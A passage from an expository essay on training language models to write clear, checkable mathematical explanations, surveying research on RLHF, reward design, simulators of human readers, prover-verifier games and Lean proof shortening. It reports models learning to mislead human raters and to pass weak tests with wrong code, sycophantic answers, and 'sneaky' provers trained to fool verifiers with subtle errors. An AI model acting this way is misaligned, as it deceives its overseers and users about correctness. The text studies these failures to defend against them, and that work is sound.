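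The experiment offers little support for giving raters more time as a remedy. The judgements behind the first row of the table had no time limit, and the model trained on them still misled people. This isn't a clean test, because those judgements were about arguments by people and GPT-4, whose mistakes may have differed from the trained model's. Wen and colleagues also gave nobody more than three minutes to judge the trained model's answers. First Proof's referees caught subtle errors when they had hours for each proof, so time probably does help experts, but nobody has shown that it is enough once a model has trained against the same experts' judgements.

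There is better evidence for checking correctness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being right, its accuracy improved, and its remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often. This supports using a correctness gate, although they did not also reward clarity.

In the programming task, the check on each program was weak. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise. The full benchmark has about 34 tests per problem. After training, wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first one its rater tried.

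The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who can't follow a program have to rely on tests, so the trained model's errors were harder to catch.

A gate for mathematical proofs could fail in the same way. Suppose it passes every correct proof and only 5% of wrong ones. If a policy makes 1,000 attempts at a hard theorem and 50 are correct, the gate will pass those 50 along with about 48 wrong ones. Nearly half of the rewarded proofs are then wrong, and further training makes similar wrong proofs more common.

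Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. The method they adapted can identify deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

Their models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and a stronger model might gain more real accuracy from the same training. Later papers have mostly built on the result rather than repeating it with new raters. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the likely consequences of an answer and showing them before asking for feedback. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that making models argue against each other helps, but that training uses AI feedback, so it doesn't establish that human raters would be harder to mislead.

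### Good writing as a sign of good mathematics

Mathematicians have long used the quality of the writing as a clue to the quality of the mathematics. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Tao explains that a terrible mathematician would also have written terribly and emphasised the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. The danger is that readers will believe something false, which is a separate concern from his argument that polish removes the friction that shows readers where to slow down.

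Suppose half of the proofs that reach a journal editor are correct. If 80% of the correct proofs are well written and only 20% of the wrong ones are, then a well-written proof has an 80% chance of being correct. If AI makes every proof well written, that chance drops to 50%, and the editor can no longer use the writing to judge whether a proof is correct. Training models to write clearly without checking what they write would make good writing a weaker sign of correctness.

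Tao proposes making AI systems produce formally verified proofs, which he thinks would in principle solve most of the problem. A formal proof would settle whether the theorem is true, but an editor would still need to know whether the prose matches it, as the Navier–Stokes manuscript showed.

Polished writing is especially risky for readers who can't check the mathematics themselves. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked people ranging from undergraduates to professors to prove undergraduate theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4. They received 25 entries containing 261 exchanges. Participants didn't know which model they were using and rated each response from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness.

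Ratings for correctness and helpfulness usually agreed, with a correlation of 0.83, but some responses scored well on one and poorly on the other. One GPT-4 proof had several critical errors and scored 2 for correctness, but it scored 4 for helpfulness because it had the right structure and mentioned the theorem the proof needed. Other responses earned full marks for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, for instance because they were too long. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who took part in separate case studies, complained about this kind of padding. When asked for a graph with eight vertices, each with three neighbours, GPT-4 would typically list each vertex's neighbours and remark every time that there were three.

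The correlation between the correctness and helpfulness ratings probably overstates how much helpfulness depends on real correctness, because the same people gave both ratings. Before they started, participants said how confident they were that they could solve each problem alone. Some who weren't confident rated wrong answers as completely correct. Someone who believes a wrong proof is likely to rate it as both correct and helpful, which raises the correlation even though the proof is wrong.

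Current models make far fewer algebraic mistakes than these older ones, but that doesn't help readers spot the mistakes that remain. Developers can reduce the risk by asking raters whether they could have solved the problem themselves, and by not relying on those who couldn't to judge correctness.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters respond to stylistic features that have little to do with content. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive, flattering or long. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model on a reward derived from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the model's answers became longer and worse.

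Developers often respond by penalising length. The 2024 study of DPO and similar methods tested such a correction and found that it did not relieve over-optimisation and might have made it worse. Smaller models, and models allowed to move less from their starting point, relied more on length as a cue. A length penalty removes one way to score highly but doesn't improve the judgements behind the score, so the policy can still raise its score by sounding more confident.

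A fixed penalty also makes sense only if raters always prefer longer texts. In some settings they prefer short ones, as Collins's participants sometimes did. A penalty would then strengthen their bias, and a model could learn to leave out the reason in Euclid's step because the short version looks tidier. It would be safer to compare explanations of similar length and check whether the extra sentences in a longer one help explain the point, though this isn't proven to solve the problem.

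People also like explanations that agree with them. A student who asks why 0.999… is less than 1 may prefer an answer that defends this mistake to one that says the two are equal. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lambert gives an extreme example from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. A user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model answered, "That's incredibly powerful." *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences skews the reward and then changes how the trained model behaves.

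In mathematics, a correctness gate should reject the flattering answer about 0.999… because it is false. But it won't reject a true explanation that praises the student's confused reasoning and then replaces it without pointing out the mistake. The student might enjoy that explanation more than a direct correction and never notice what was wrong.

### Preferred explanations and useful ones

An explanation can be true, short and modest and still fail to help. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people can tell in advance what will help them. They gave 126 people school-level maths problems and trivia questions, with two AI-written plans for each. Participants said which plan they expected to help more, then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to find the answer. The study collected 5,584 comparisons between plans and 4,388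 attempts to answer.

The researchers measured how helpful each plan was by combining people's accuracy and speed, adjusting for differences in skill. People preferred the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also did about equally well with plans they had preferred and plans they had rejected, so differences in taste don't explain the result.

Participants favoured plans that were brief or that echoed the wording of the question, but neither feature predicted success. The researchers found that in the 129 cases where participants preferred the less helpful plan, they had missed unexpected flaws, been drawn to steps that were only superficially appealing, or avoided unfamiliar methods. Training on such preferences could teach a model to avoid an unfamiliar argument even when it is the best way to understand a theorem. Existing reward models also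 scored the preferred plans above the helpful ones.

Many failures happened when people carried out valid steps badly, so checking the plans for correctness would not have fixed the problem. A mathematical explanation can fail the same way if it tells a student to "apply induction" and the student doesn't know what to apply it to.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found a similar gap. Participants received actionable explanations, "placebic" ones designed to look like explanations but offer no useful information, or none at all. Only the actionable explanations improved performance, but participants were just as satisfied with the placebic ones. Participants who performed well also tended to be more satisfied with their explanations, whatever the quality. A rater who has just solved a problem may therefore give the explanation too much credit.

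People sometimes prefer the explanations that help them most. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people preferred explanations in words to maps highlighting which features had influenced an AI system's decision, and they also performed better with the words. The formats were very different, which probably made the better one easier to recognise. But the people who liked the maps best didn't perform best with them. A reward model trained on an individual's preferences could therefore favour explanations that the person enjoys but doesn't learn more from.

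Comprehension questions can expose this problem because they test what readers can do rather than how they feel. In both *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* and *Beyond Satisfaction*, measuring people's performance revealed differences that asking for their opinions had missed. These studies support using such questions to evaluate explanations, but neither trained a model to improve its readers' performance, so they don't show whether rewarding measured understanding would produce better explanations. For Euclid's step, a developer could ask students whether 30,031 is prime. Students who believed the wrong version would say yes, even if they had found it clear.

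## Rewarding what readers can do after reading

A developer can train a model to write clearer explanations by rewarding those that lead students to right answers, without asking the students which explanation they liked. For example, each student could read one explanation of Euclid's step and then say whether 30,031 is prime.

### The gain over no explanation

The share of right answers can mislead, because some students would have answered correctly anyway. Suppose 55% answer correctly with no explanation, 80% after the full version, 65% after the short one and 15% after the wrong one, so the gains are +25, +10 and −40 percentage points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, call this gain the behavioural value of an explanation, defined as people's expected score on a task with the explanation minus their expected score without it.

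Ideally, a developer would test the same student with and without the explanation, but a student who has read it can't then be tested as if they hadn't. The usual solution is to choose at random which students receive the explanation and compare the two groups' average scores.

Subtracting the score students get without an explanation makes no difference to GRPO if all the explanations in a group cover the same step for the same kind of student, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean anyway. The subtraction matters when the developer decides whether to use the trained model, because the best of four explanations may still leave students worse off than no explanation.

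Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation derived entirely from information the reasoner already has. Similarly, someone who could see every consequence of the axioms would have no use for Euclid's proof.

Explanations help people with some tasks but not others. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people classified text with an AI system's help. Heatmaps that highlighted important words raised people's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews by 10 points. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Those explanations contained almost nothing useful that people hadn't already taken into account.

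Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so much of the heatmaps' benefit may not have depended on which words they highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. A good test of Euclid's step would include a third group of students who read something equally long but useless, such as a paragraph about Euclid's life.

### A simulator of human decisions

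In October, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* how to reward good decisions without testing people on every explanation. They trained a model, called a simulator, to predict what people will decide after reading an explanation, and used its predictions as the reward.

The task was to decide whether a person or an AI model had written a short Reddit post. The researchers took 2,260 posts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 write a counterpart to each from a summary. For some of these posts, three models wrote hints about what to look for, without giving a verdict. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts with the hints on screen. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

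Training then went like this:

1. Qwen 3.6, an openly available language model, reads a post and its hints, and the researchers record the activity in its last layer.
2. Five small neural networks learn to predict from that activity whether a person will answer "AI". The simulator averages their predictions.
3. The policy, which starts as a copy of Qwen 3.6, writes eight sets of hints for a new post. For each set, the simulator estimates the probability q that a person would decide correctly.
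4. GRPO makes the hints with the highest rewards more likely, with a KL penalty and a small penalty for length.

The reward is

r = max(1 + log q, −5).

Raising q from 50% to 90% adds about 0.59 to the reward, while lowering it from 50% to 10% subtracts about 1.61. The reward therefore strongly discourages hints that would mislead most people.

On posts left out of its training, the simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. People often disagreed about the same post and hints, so the researchers calculated that always predicting the majority's answer would be right only 72.9% of the time. A simulator given only the posts was right 60.8% of the time, which shows that the hints affected people's decisions and that the full simulator had partly learned how.

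Shu and colleagues then tested the trained model's hints on 693 people, along with hints from models trained on three other rewards. This table gives the percentage of correct decisions, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts:

| What training rewarded | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions predicted from human data | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Decisions predicted from a language model's data | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
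| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| An AI judge's preferences | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The last row is weaker evidence against preference training than it looks, because the preferences came from Qwen 3.6 rather than people. Even for AI posts, Qwen chose hints that pointed towards a human author 83.6% of the time. The researchers also trained the model in that row with direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of comparisons, while the other models wrote new hints during training. A fairer comparison would use human preferences and the same training method for every model.

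The trial had no group without hints, so it doesn't measure the gain that Guo and colleagues define. It also doesn't show what the participants learned. For example, one AI-written post describes feeling "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint to look for neatly balanced emotions suggests that AI wrote it, while a hint to look for informal, emotional language suggests that a person did. In the original data, volunteers judged AI posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed towards AI and 37.3% when they pointed towards a person. The policy may have learned to work out whether AI or a person wrote the post and reveal the answer through the wording of its hints.

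If so, a plain verdict would be more useful. The version of Qwen that learned to give its own verdicts was right 85.7% of the time. Shu and colleagues withheld verdicts so that people would judge for themselves, but the trial measured only decisions made with hints. Asking the same participants to judge new posts without hints would show whether they had become better at judging posts.

### Rewards from a flow model

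Another method rewards explanations that let a reader work out what an AI system decided. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to programs playing the strategy game StarCraft II and to multiple-choice questions, among other tasks. The model that writes the explanation receives the situation but not the decision, so it can't just repeat it.

The reward is meant to reflect how differently people judge the same explanation. Yang and colleagues had no large set of human judgements, so they used three small language models in place of human readers. Given the situation and the explanation, each model scored every possible decision. The researchers then trained a flow model, a kind of model more often used to generate images, to produce similar scores.

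For a question with four possible answers, the flow model starts with four random numbers and moves them in small steps until they become scores for the four answers. Different starting numbers can lead to different scores, much as different readers can reach different conclusions. If z₀ is the random starting point and z₁ is a stand-in reader's scores, training minimises the average of

‖(z₁ − z₀) − v(zₜ, t)‖², where zₜ = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₀.

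Here t runs from 0 to 1, and v is the direction in which the model moves the numbers at time t. Training with this formula teaches the model to move them from noise to plausible scores in as straight a line as possible.

The reward is the average score that the flow model gives the true decision, and this averaging again removes the variation among readers. An explanation that half the readers love and the other half can't follow can get the same reward as one that everyone finds passable.

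The method also rewards each sentence by how much it changes the true decision's score. If the score starts at 0.25 and four sentences move it to 0.30, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.80 in turn, their rewards are 0.05, 0.40, −0.05 and 0.15. This is one answer to the credit assignment problem, since the second sentence gets credit for most of the increase.

Yang and colleagues prove that the flow model can remove some of the stand-in readers' errors. Their main theorem assumes that these errors are random noise of a known shape, and the result is most accurate when the developer guesses the amount of noise correctly. Random noise is a generous assumption. If all three models overrate confident writing, their errors are in the same direction, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the flow model to correct them.

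The flow model helped in practice. GPT-4o, acting as the reader, correctly inferred 76.4% of the StarCraft decisions from the explanations, compared with 64.0% when the researchers used the stand-in readers' scores directly as the reward. In a human test on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, 45 people read three samples each and tried to predict the correct answer. They succeeded 89.2% of the time with this method's explanations, compared with 63.5% and 59.1% for two other training methods.

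That is a large difference, though from a small study. Readers of a worked maths solution can also find the answer by looking at the last line. Yang and colleagues checked for this by hiding any explicit statement of the answer, and GPT-4o's accuracy on MathQA fell by only 3.6 points. But predicting the answer to a maths problem is close to solving it, so these results don't show that people could predict a StarCraft program's next move. Even if they could, the explanation might give a sensible reason that played no part in the program's choice.

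### Teachers that already know the answer

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) describes language models trained to explain solutions they didn't have to discover, much as a schoolteacher explains a theorem. These Reinforcement-Learned Teachers receive a problem and its solution, and write an explanation that connects the two. A student model reads the explanation, and the teacher's reward depends on the probability the student then assigns to the correct solution.

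This reward alone would teach the teacher to copy out the solution, so Cetin and colleagues subtract a penalty. The reward is

r = S − λK.

S is the average log probability that the student gives to the solution's tokens, plus a weighted term for the least likely token. K measures how surprising the explanation's tokens are to a student who hasn't seen the solution, compared with the teacher, who has. It also combines an average with a weighted term for the worst case, so that one baffling step isn't averaged away among many easy ones. λ sets the size of the penalty.

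Suppose the problem is to factorise 30,031. A teacher who knows that the answer is 59 × 509 could write "try dividing by 59". This works, but a student who doesn't know the answer has no reason to start there. The teacher would get a smaller penalty for trying 17, 19, 23 and so on, because each step makes sense to a student who doesn't yet know the answer. The student also sees the earlier steps, so the teacher can reduce the penalty for a surprising idea by preparing the student for it. Readers of the Riemann proof would want the same preparation before the chain of length √X.

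To test the method, Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with 7 billion parameters and then trained new students on its explanations. They compared these students with others trained on explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, after another model had tidied them up. The table gives the students' average accuracy on two sets of competition maths problems and one of graduate-level science questions:

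| Student | Before training | After DeepSeek-R1's explanations | After the small teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 39.2% | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, 17,000 examples | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, 1,000 examples | 53.2% | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32 billion parameters, 17,000 examples | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The small teacher did better every time, and its advantage was largest with only 1,000 examples. Some of the differences are less certain because one of the competition sets has only 30 problems. The announcement by Sakana AI, where the researchers work, gives 26.3% and 18.9% for the smaller student, but these appear to be improvements relative to the untrained student, not accuracies.

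The reward also predicted how much students would learn. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. The correlation between rank and the students' later accuracy was more than 0.89.

It is much less clear that these explanations would teach a person. A student model can train on thousands of explanations, and it can learn from long, repetitive text that a person would stop reading. It may also benefit from features that make no difference to people. Cetin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's low-reward explanations often mentioned using a calculator or made small jokes. Mentioning a calculator is a problem for a language model that learns to imitate the explanation, but not for a person, who can use one.

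The other experiments give mixed evidence on whether models can stand in for human readers. Yang and colleagues used model readers to reward explanations, and people did well with those explanations. But Shu and colleagues got much better results from a simulator of people than from a simulator of a language model. When their language model played a participant, it judged 76.4% of the posts correctly, while real participants were close to chance. The model could probably already recognise AI writing, so it needed hints less than people did. A model may be a more useful stand-in if it lacks the same knowledge as the intended reader.

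In a simple, direct test, developers could take pairs of explanations that a model student's reward ranks far apart, randomly assign human students one explanation from each pair, and see whether students solve more problems after reading the higher-ranked one.

### Explaining human choices

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to explain people's choices. The model reads about a choice, such as $27 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. It writes out its reasoning, then predicts what share of people will choose each option. If it predicts that 60% will take the gamble and 71% did, its reward is 1 − |0.60 − 0.71|, or 0.89. It also gets a small bonus for using the right format, but the reward doesn't measure whether the reasoning helps a reader.

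After training on about 13,000 such problems, the model predicted choices about as well as models that had learned to predict without reasoning. Its reasoning affected its predictions. When Zhu and colleagues gave the trained model the untrained model's reasoning, the trained model's mean squared error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695. When they gave the untrained model the trained model's reasoning, the untrained model's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212.

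People judged the reasoning only after training was finished. Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, compared reasoning from before and after training and found the trained model's more reasonable in 61.5% of trials. That result is just statistically significant at the usual threshold, but it doesn't show that the volunteers learned anything from the reasoning. To test that, the study could have asked them to read the reasoning and then predict how other people would choose in a new gamble.

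This kind of reward does little to keep a model's reasoning readable. In a control experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with random numbers. The model learned to predict 50% every time, and its reasoning degenerated into gibberish in several languages. Good reasoning could no longer improve its predictions, so the reward no longer favored reasoning that made sense. A reward based on what readers can do would have fallen as soon as they stopped understanding the text.

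### A test for proofs

For mathematical proofs, a developer could measure understanding with three tasks. Take the fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n².

Readers could prove a variant, such as a formula for the sum of the first n even numbers. Someone who understood the proof with L-shaped layers could start from a row of two cells and add layers of 4, 6, 8 and so on to get a rectangle of n by n + 1 cells, so the sum is n(n + 1). Someone who had read only the inductive proof might know how to check this formula but not how to find it.

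Readers could also look for a planted error. After the explanation, they would read a new copy of the proof with a mistake in it, such as giving the next odd number as 2n − 1 instead of 2n + 1. Some readers should receive a correct copy, because otherwise a person who always claims to see an error would get full marks. This task comes closest to measuring legibility, which includes how easily readers notice mistakes. It is also easy to grade because the developer knows where the error is.

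Finally, readers could explain the key idea in their own words, for instance that each odd number is exactly enough to extend one square to the next. This would identify readers who can follow every line without understanding the idea. But somebody has to grade the answers, and a reader can do well by remembering a sentence from the overview.

The developer would give half the readers the explanation and the other half only the proof, then use the difference between the two groups' scores as the reward. The developer would still need a correctness gate, because an explanation can help with all three tasks while containing a false remark that none of them tests.

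Such tests need many readers. If 60% of readers succeed after one explanation and 50% after another, a developer needs about 390 readers for each to detect the difference reliably. If each reader takes half an hour and earns $20 an hour, the comparison costs about $7,800, while asking three experts which explanation they prefer could cost $300. The developer also needs new readers for each test of the same proof, because earlier readers have already seen it.

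A simulator would make this more affordable because it can pool results across many explanations, even with only a few results for each. Shu and colleagues had only about four decisions for each set of hints. Collecting 21,263 half-hour test results would take about 10,600 hours and cost roughly $213,000 at the same rate, which is within the range of ordinary preference-data budgets. But Shu and colleagues' volunteers were unpaid and did a much quicker task. It may also be harder to predict whether a student will prove a variant than whether someone will click "AI".

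Rewarding lasting understanding is harder. A student who can prove the variant straight away may have forgotten the idea a week later. If readers learn from struggling with a text, as Tao argues, an immediate test could also favour explanations that are too smooth. But Cetin and colleagues trained their small teacher for 125 steps, and waiting a week at each step would have taken about 2.4 years. Delayed tests are more practical as data for a simulator, or as an occasional check on the model.

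The policy could also learn to prepare readers for the test questions without improving their broader understanding. If the variants always involve even numbers, it could earn a high reward by ending every explanation with the formula for even numbers. Developers can make this harder by choosing the questions after the policy has written its explanation. They can also train on one task and evaluate on another. If readers get better at proving variants but no better at finding planted errors, the explanations may be helping only with the variants.

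Fewer tasks work for research proofs. A variant of a new theorem may itself be an open problem, so a reader's failure to prove it wouldn't mean the explanation was bad. Finding planted errors is a more realistic task, but very few people could attempt even that for a proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis.

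## Using models in place of human judges

Language models can read far more explanations than people can, and for much less money. Developers already use them to score proofs, as in ProofRank, and use student models' success as a reward. But a model's score is useful for training only if it predicts how well people will understand or check the text.

### Why the checker should be weak

A very capable model can be a poor judge of clarity because it can fill in missing steps. It can work out from the short version of Euclid's step why the new prime factor is not on the list, and may miss that the text leaves out the reason. A weaker model depends more on the text, so if it can still tell correct solutions from wrong ones, the text probably includes the steps a reader needs, and people may also find it easier to check.

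Weak models and people have different weaknesses, though, so somebody has to test whether text that suits the model also suits people.

### The prover-verifier game

Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games in 2021 and tried them on simple yes-or-no tasks. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to written solutions of grade-school maths problems. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Later work on training models to write checkable solutions starts from this version of the game.

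The verifier in this game is a small model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover is a much larger model that writes solutions. It earns rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when its role is helpful, and with wrong solutions when its role is sneaky. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the prover took about a thousand times as much computing power as pretraining the verifier.

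The researchers split the problems into two halves, one for each model, and trained them in rounds:

1. The verifier learns from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, as a reward model does, but the winner is the solution with the right final answer, not the one a rater preferred.
2. The prover writes solutions in both roles, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The verifier doesn't change during this step.
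3. The researchers stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful prover's correct ones do.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting points and begin again.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier difficult mistakes to learn from, and these became subtler over the rounds of training. In OpenAI's published examples, a first-round solution to the problem about Shawna multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. A third-round solution multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

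To calculate the prover's reward, the researchers take several solutions to one problem and subtract their mean verifier score from each score. A solution below the mean earns −1. A solution above it earns its distance from the mean if it suits the prover's role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. Suppose the prover wrote these four solutions:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Distance from mean | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
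|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but convincing | 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct and fairly convincing | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Obviously wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover earns a positive reward only for the second solution. A correct solution that the verifier can't follow earns as low a reward as an obvious mistake.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a correctness gate, which gave the verifier's score to every solution that suited its prover's role and −2 to every other solution. It worked worse than their other reward. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell which prover had written a solution without checking the mathematics. With the gate, a very small model could tell the two provers apart throughout training, but with the other reward it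 could hardly do so by the last round. This shows that a verifier can learn to rely on style if style predicts correctness, though it doesn't make gates a bad idea in general.

In theory, the game should produce completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover writes only correct solutions and the verifier accepts them all. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scores first and the provers respond as well as they can. The proof assumes provers that can produce any text, so it doesn't guarantee either property for real models. In practice, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to fool the verifier in later rounds.

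The verifier's size also affected training. Results were similar with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into rambling. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that different training settings would have fixed both problems. A verifier for research proofs would presumably also have to be weaker than the prover but know enough mathematics to follow the argument.

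### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, the researchers rewarded a prover only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. This is direct evidence that rewarding only correct answers can make a model's writing worse.

To find out whether people noticed the difference, Kirchner and colleagues showed solutions to 75 paid contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each was valid. They couldn't use calculators or scratch paper, and they didn't learn whether they had judged correctly. Each worked for at most four hours, to limit tiredness and practice effects, and saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the prover. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and left out four contractors who did no better than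 chance.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the highly optimised correctness-only prover as on less optimised ones. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the contractors judged both models' solutions about equally well.

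The prover trained in the game still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the first prover and 80% for the second, a tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement of training on correctness alone, so the starting model must have solved about 40%. The tax may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

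The abstract of the 2024 paper also claims that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. That claim is much weaker because it comes from a pilot study with only ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have changed their accuracy, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. The same pilot found no significant change in accuracy when a prover without separate roles was trained only to maximise the verifier's score.

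The main study supports using a weak verifier for one kind of legibility, which is how easily people can spot mistakes in solutions to routine problems. It didn't test whether anyone learned more from the solutions. The game also requires problems with known answers, and a proof of a new theorem doesn't end in a number that can be checked against one. To use the game on proofs, developers would have to get Lean or experts to label each proof as correct or incorrect.

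The reasoning of more recent models can still be hard for weaker models to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, took reasoning that 12 models had written before giving correct answers, gave small models the first part of it, and had them finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, but its reasoning ranked second to last in helpfulness. Across the 12 models, accuracy and helpfulness correlated at −0.39. Shorter reasoning wasn't always more helpful. Gemma 3 12B wrote an average of 686 tokens and ranked seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 and ranked second. People might still prefer the shorter text, but the study didn't test them.

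### A translator that keeps the solver's answer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might come from making one model solve a problem and explain it in the same text. A second model could instead turn the first one's rough work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026.

A solver is first trained only to get correct answers, then left unchanged. A faithful translator reads the solver's work and rewrites it for a small verifier, keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator also receives the correct answer, so that it can avoid that answer and argue convincingly for a wrong one. As in the earlier game, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and training alternates between the verifier and the translators.

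The faithful translator gets a penalty of −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if the verifier finds its solution less convincing than average. Otherwise, a convincing translation earns a positive reward if the solver's answer was correct and a negative one if it was wrong. The translator therefore has to report wrong answers without making them persuasive.

Kim and Lee used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator, and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion as verifier. Both models were old by 2026. On 1,024 test problems, they got these results:

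| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so there was almost no legibility tax. This follows from the design, since a translator that copies every answer can't lose accuracy. The ordinary game also did much worse than it had in 2024. Kim and Lee think this may be partly because their prover had no space to reason before writing its solution.

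The evidence for better legibility is thin. In the second round, the sneaky translator took longer to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, which suggests the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee also thought the faithful translator's solutions were generally shorter and better structured than before. They left experiments with human readers to future work.

They also use "faithful" more narrowly than is usual for explanations. Here it means only that the translation's final answer matches the solver's, so the translator can replace the solver's reasoning with a completely different argument. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and in those cases the translator has to present a wrong answer to the reader. An experiment with people should test whether they notice those mistakes more easily in the translation than in the original.

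### Rewarding shorter Lean proofs

Software can measure the length of a Lean proof and check that it is correct, so developers can calculate a reward without a model judge. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used such a reward in *ProofOptimizer* to train a model that simplifies Lean proofs. One proof they wanted to shorten, for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, was 4,357 lines long, 16 times as long as its informal counterpart.

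If x is the original proof and y the new one, the reward is

(|x| − |y|) / |x|

when y is valid and no longer than x, and 0 otherwise. The bars count Lean tokens, ignoring comments and line breaks. A valid proof that shrinks from 100 tokens to 40 therefore earns 0.6, and a ten-token proof that Lean rejects earns nothing. This is a correctness gate with brevity as the reward.

Gu and colleagues broke long proofs into smaller theorems and had another model prove 145,000 of them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. In the first, the model wrote four shorter versions of each proof, Lean checked them, and the model learned from the shortest valid version if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. In the second, a form of GRPO compared eight attempts at a time. The second method worked better when the model had one attempt at each test proof, but it made the attempts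 more alike, which matters when generating many and keeping the best.

The best results came from shortening a proof repeatedly, starting each time from the shortest valid version so far. The figures below are averages, and the reduction is the average of each proof's own percentage:

| Problems | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reduction |
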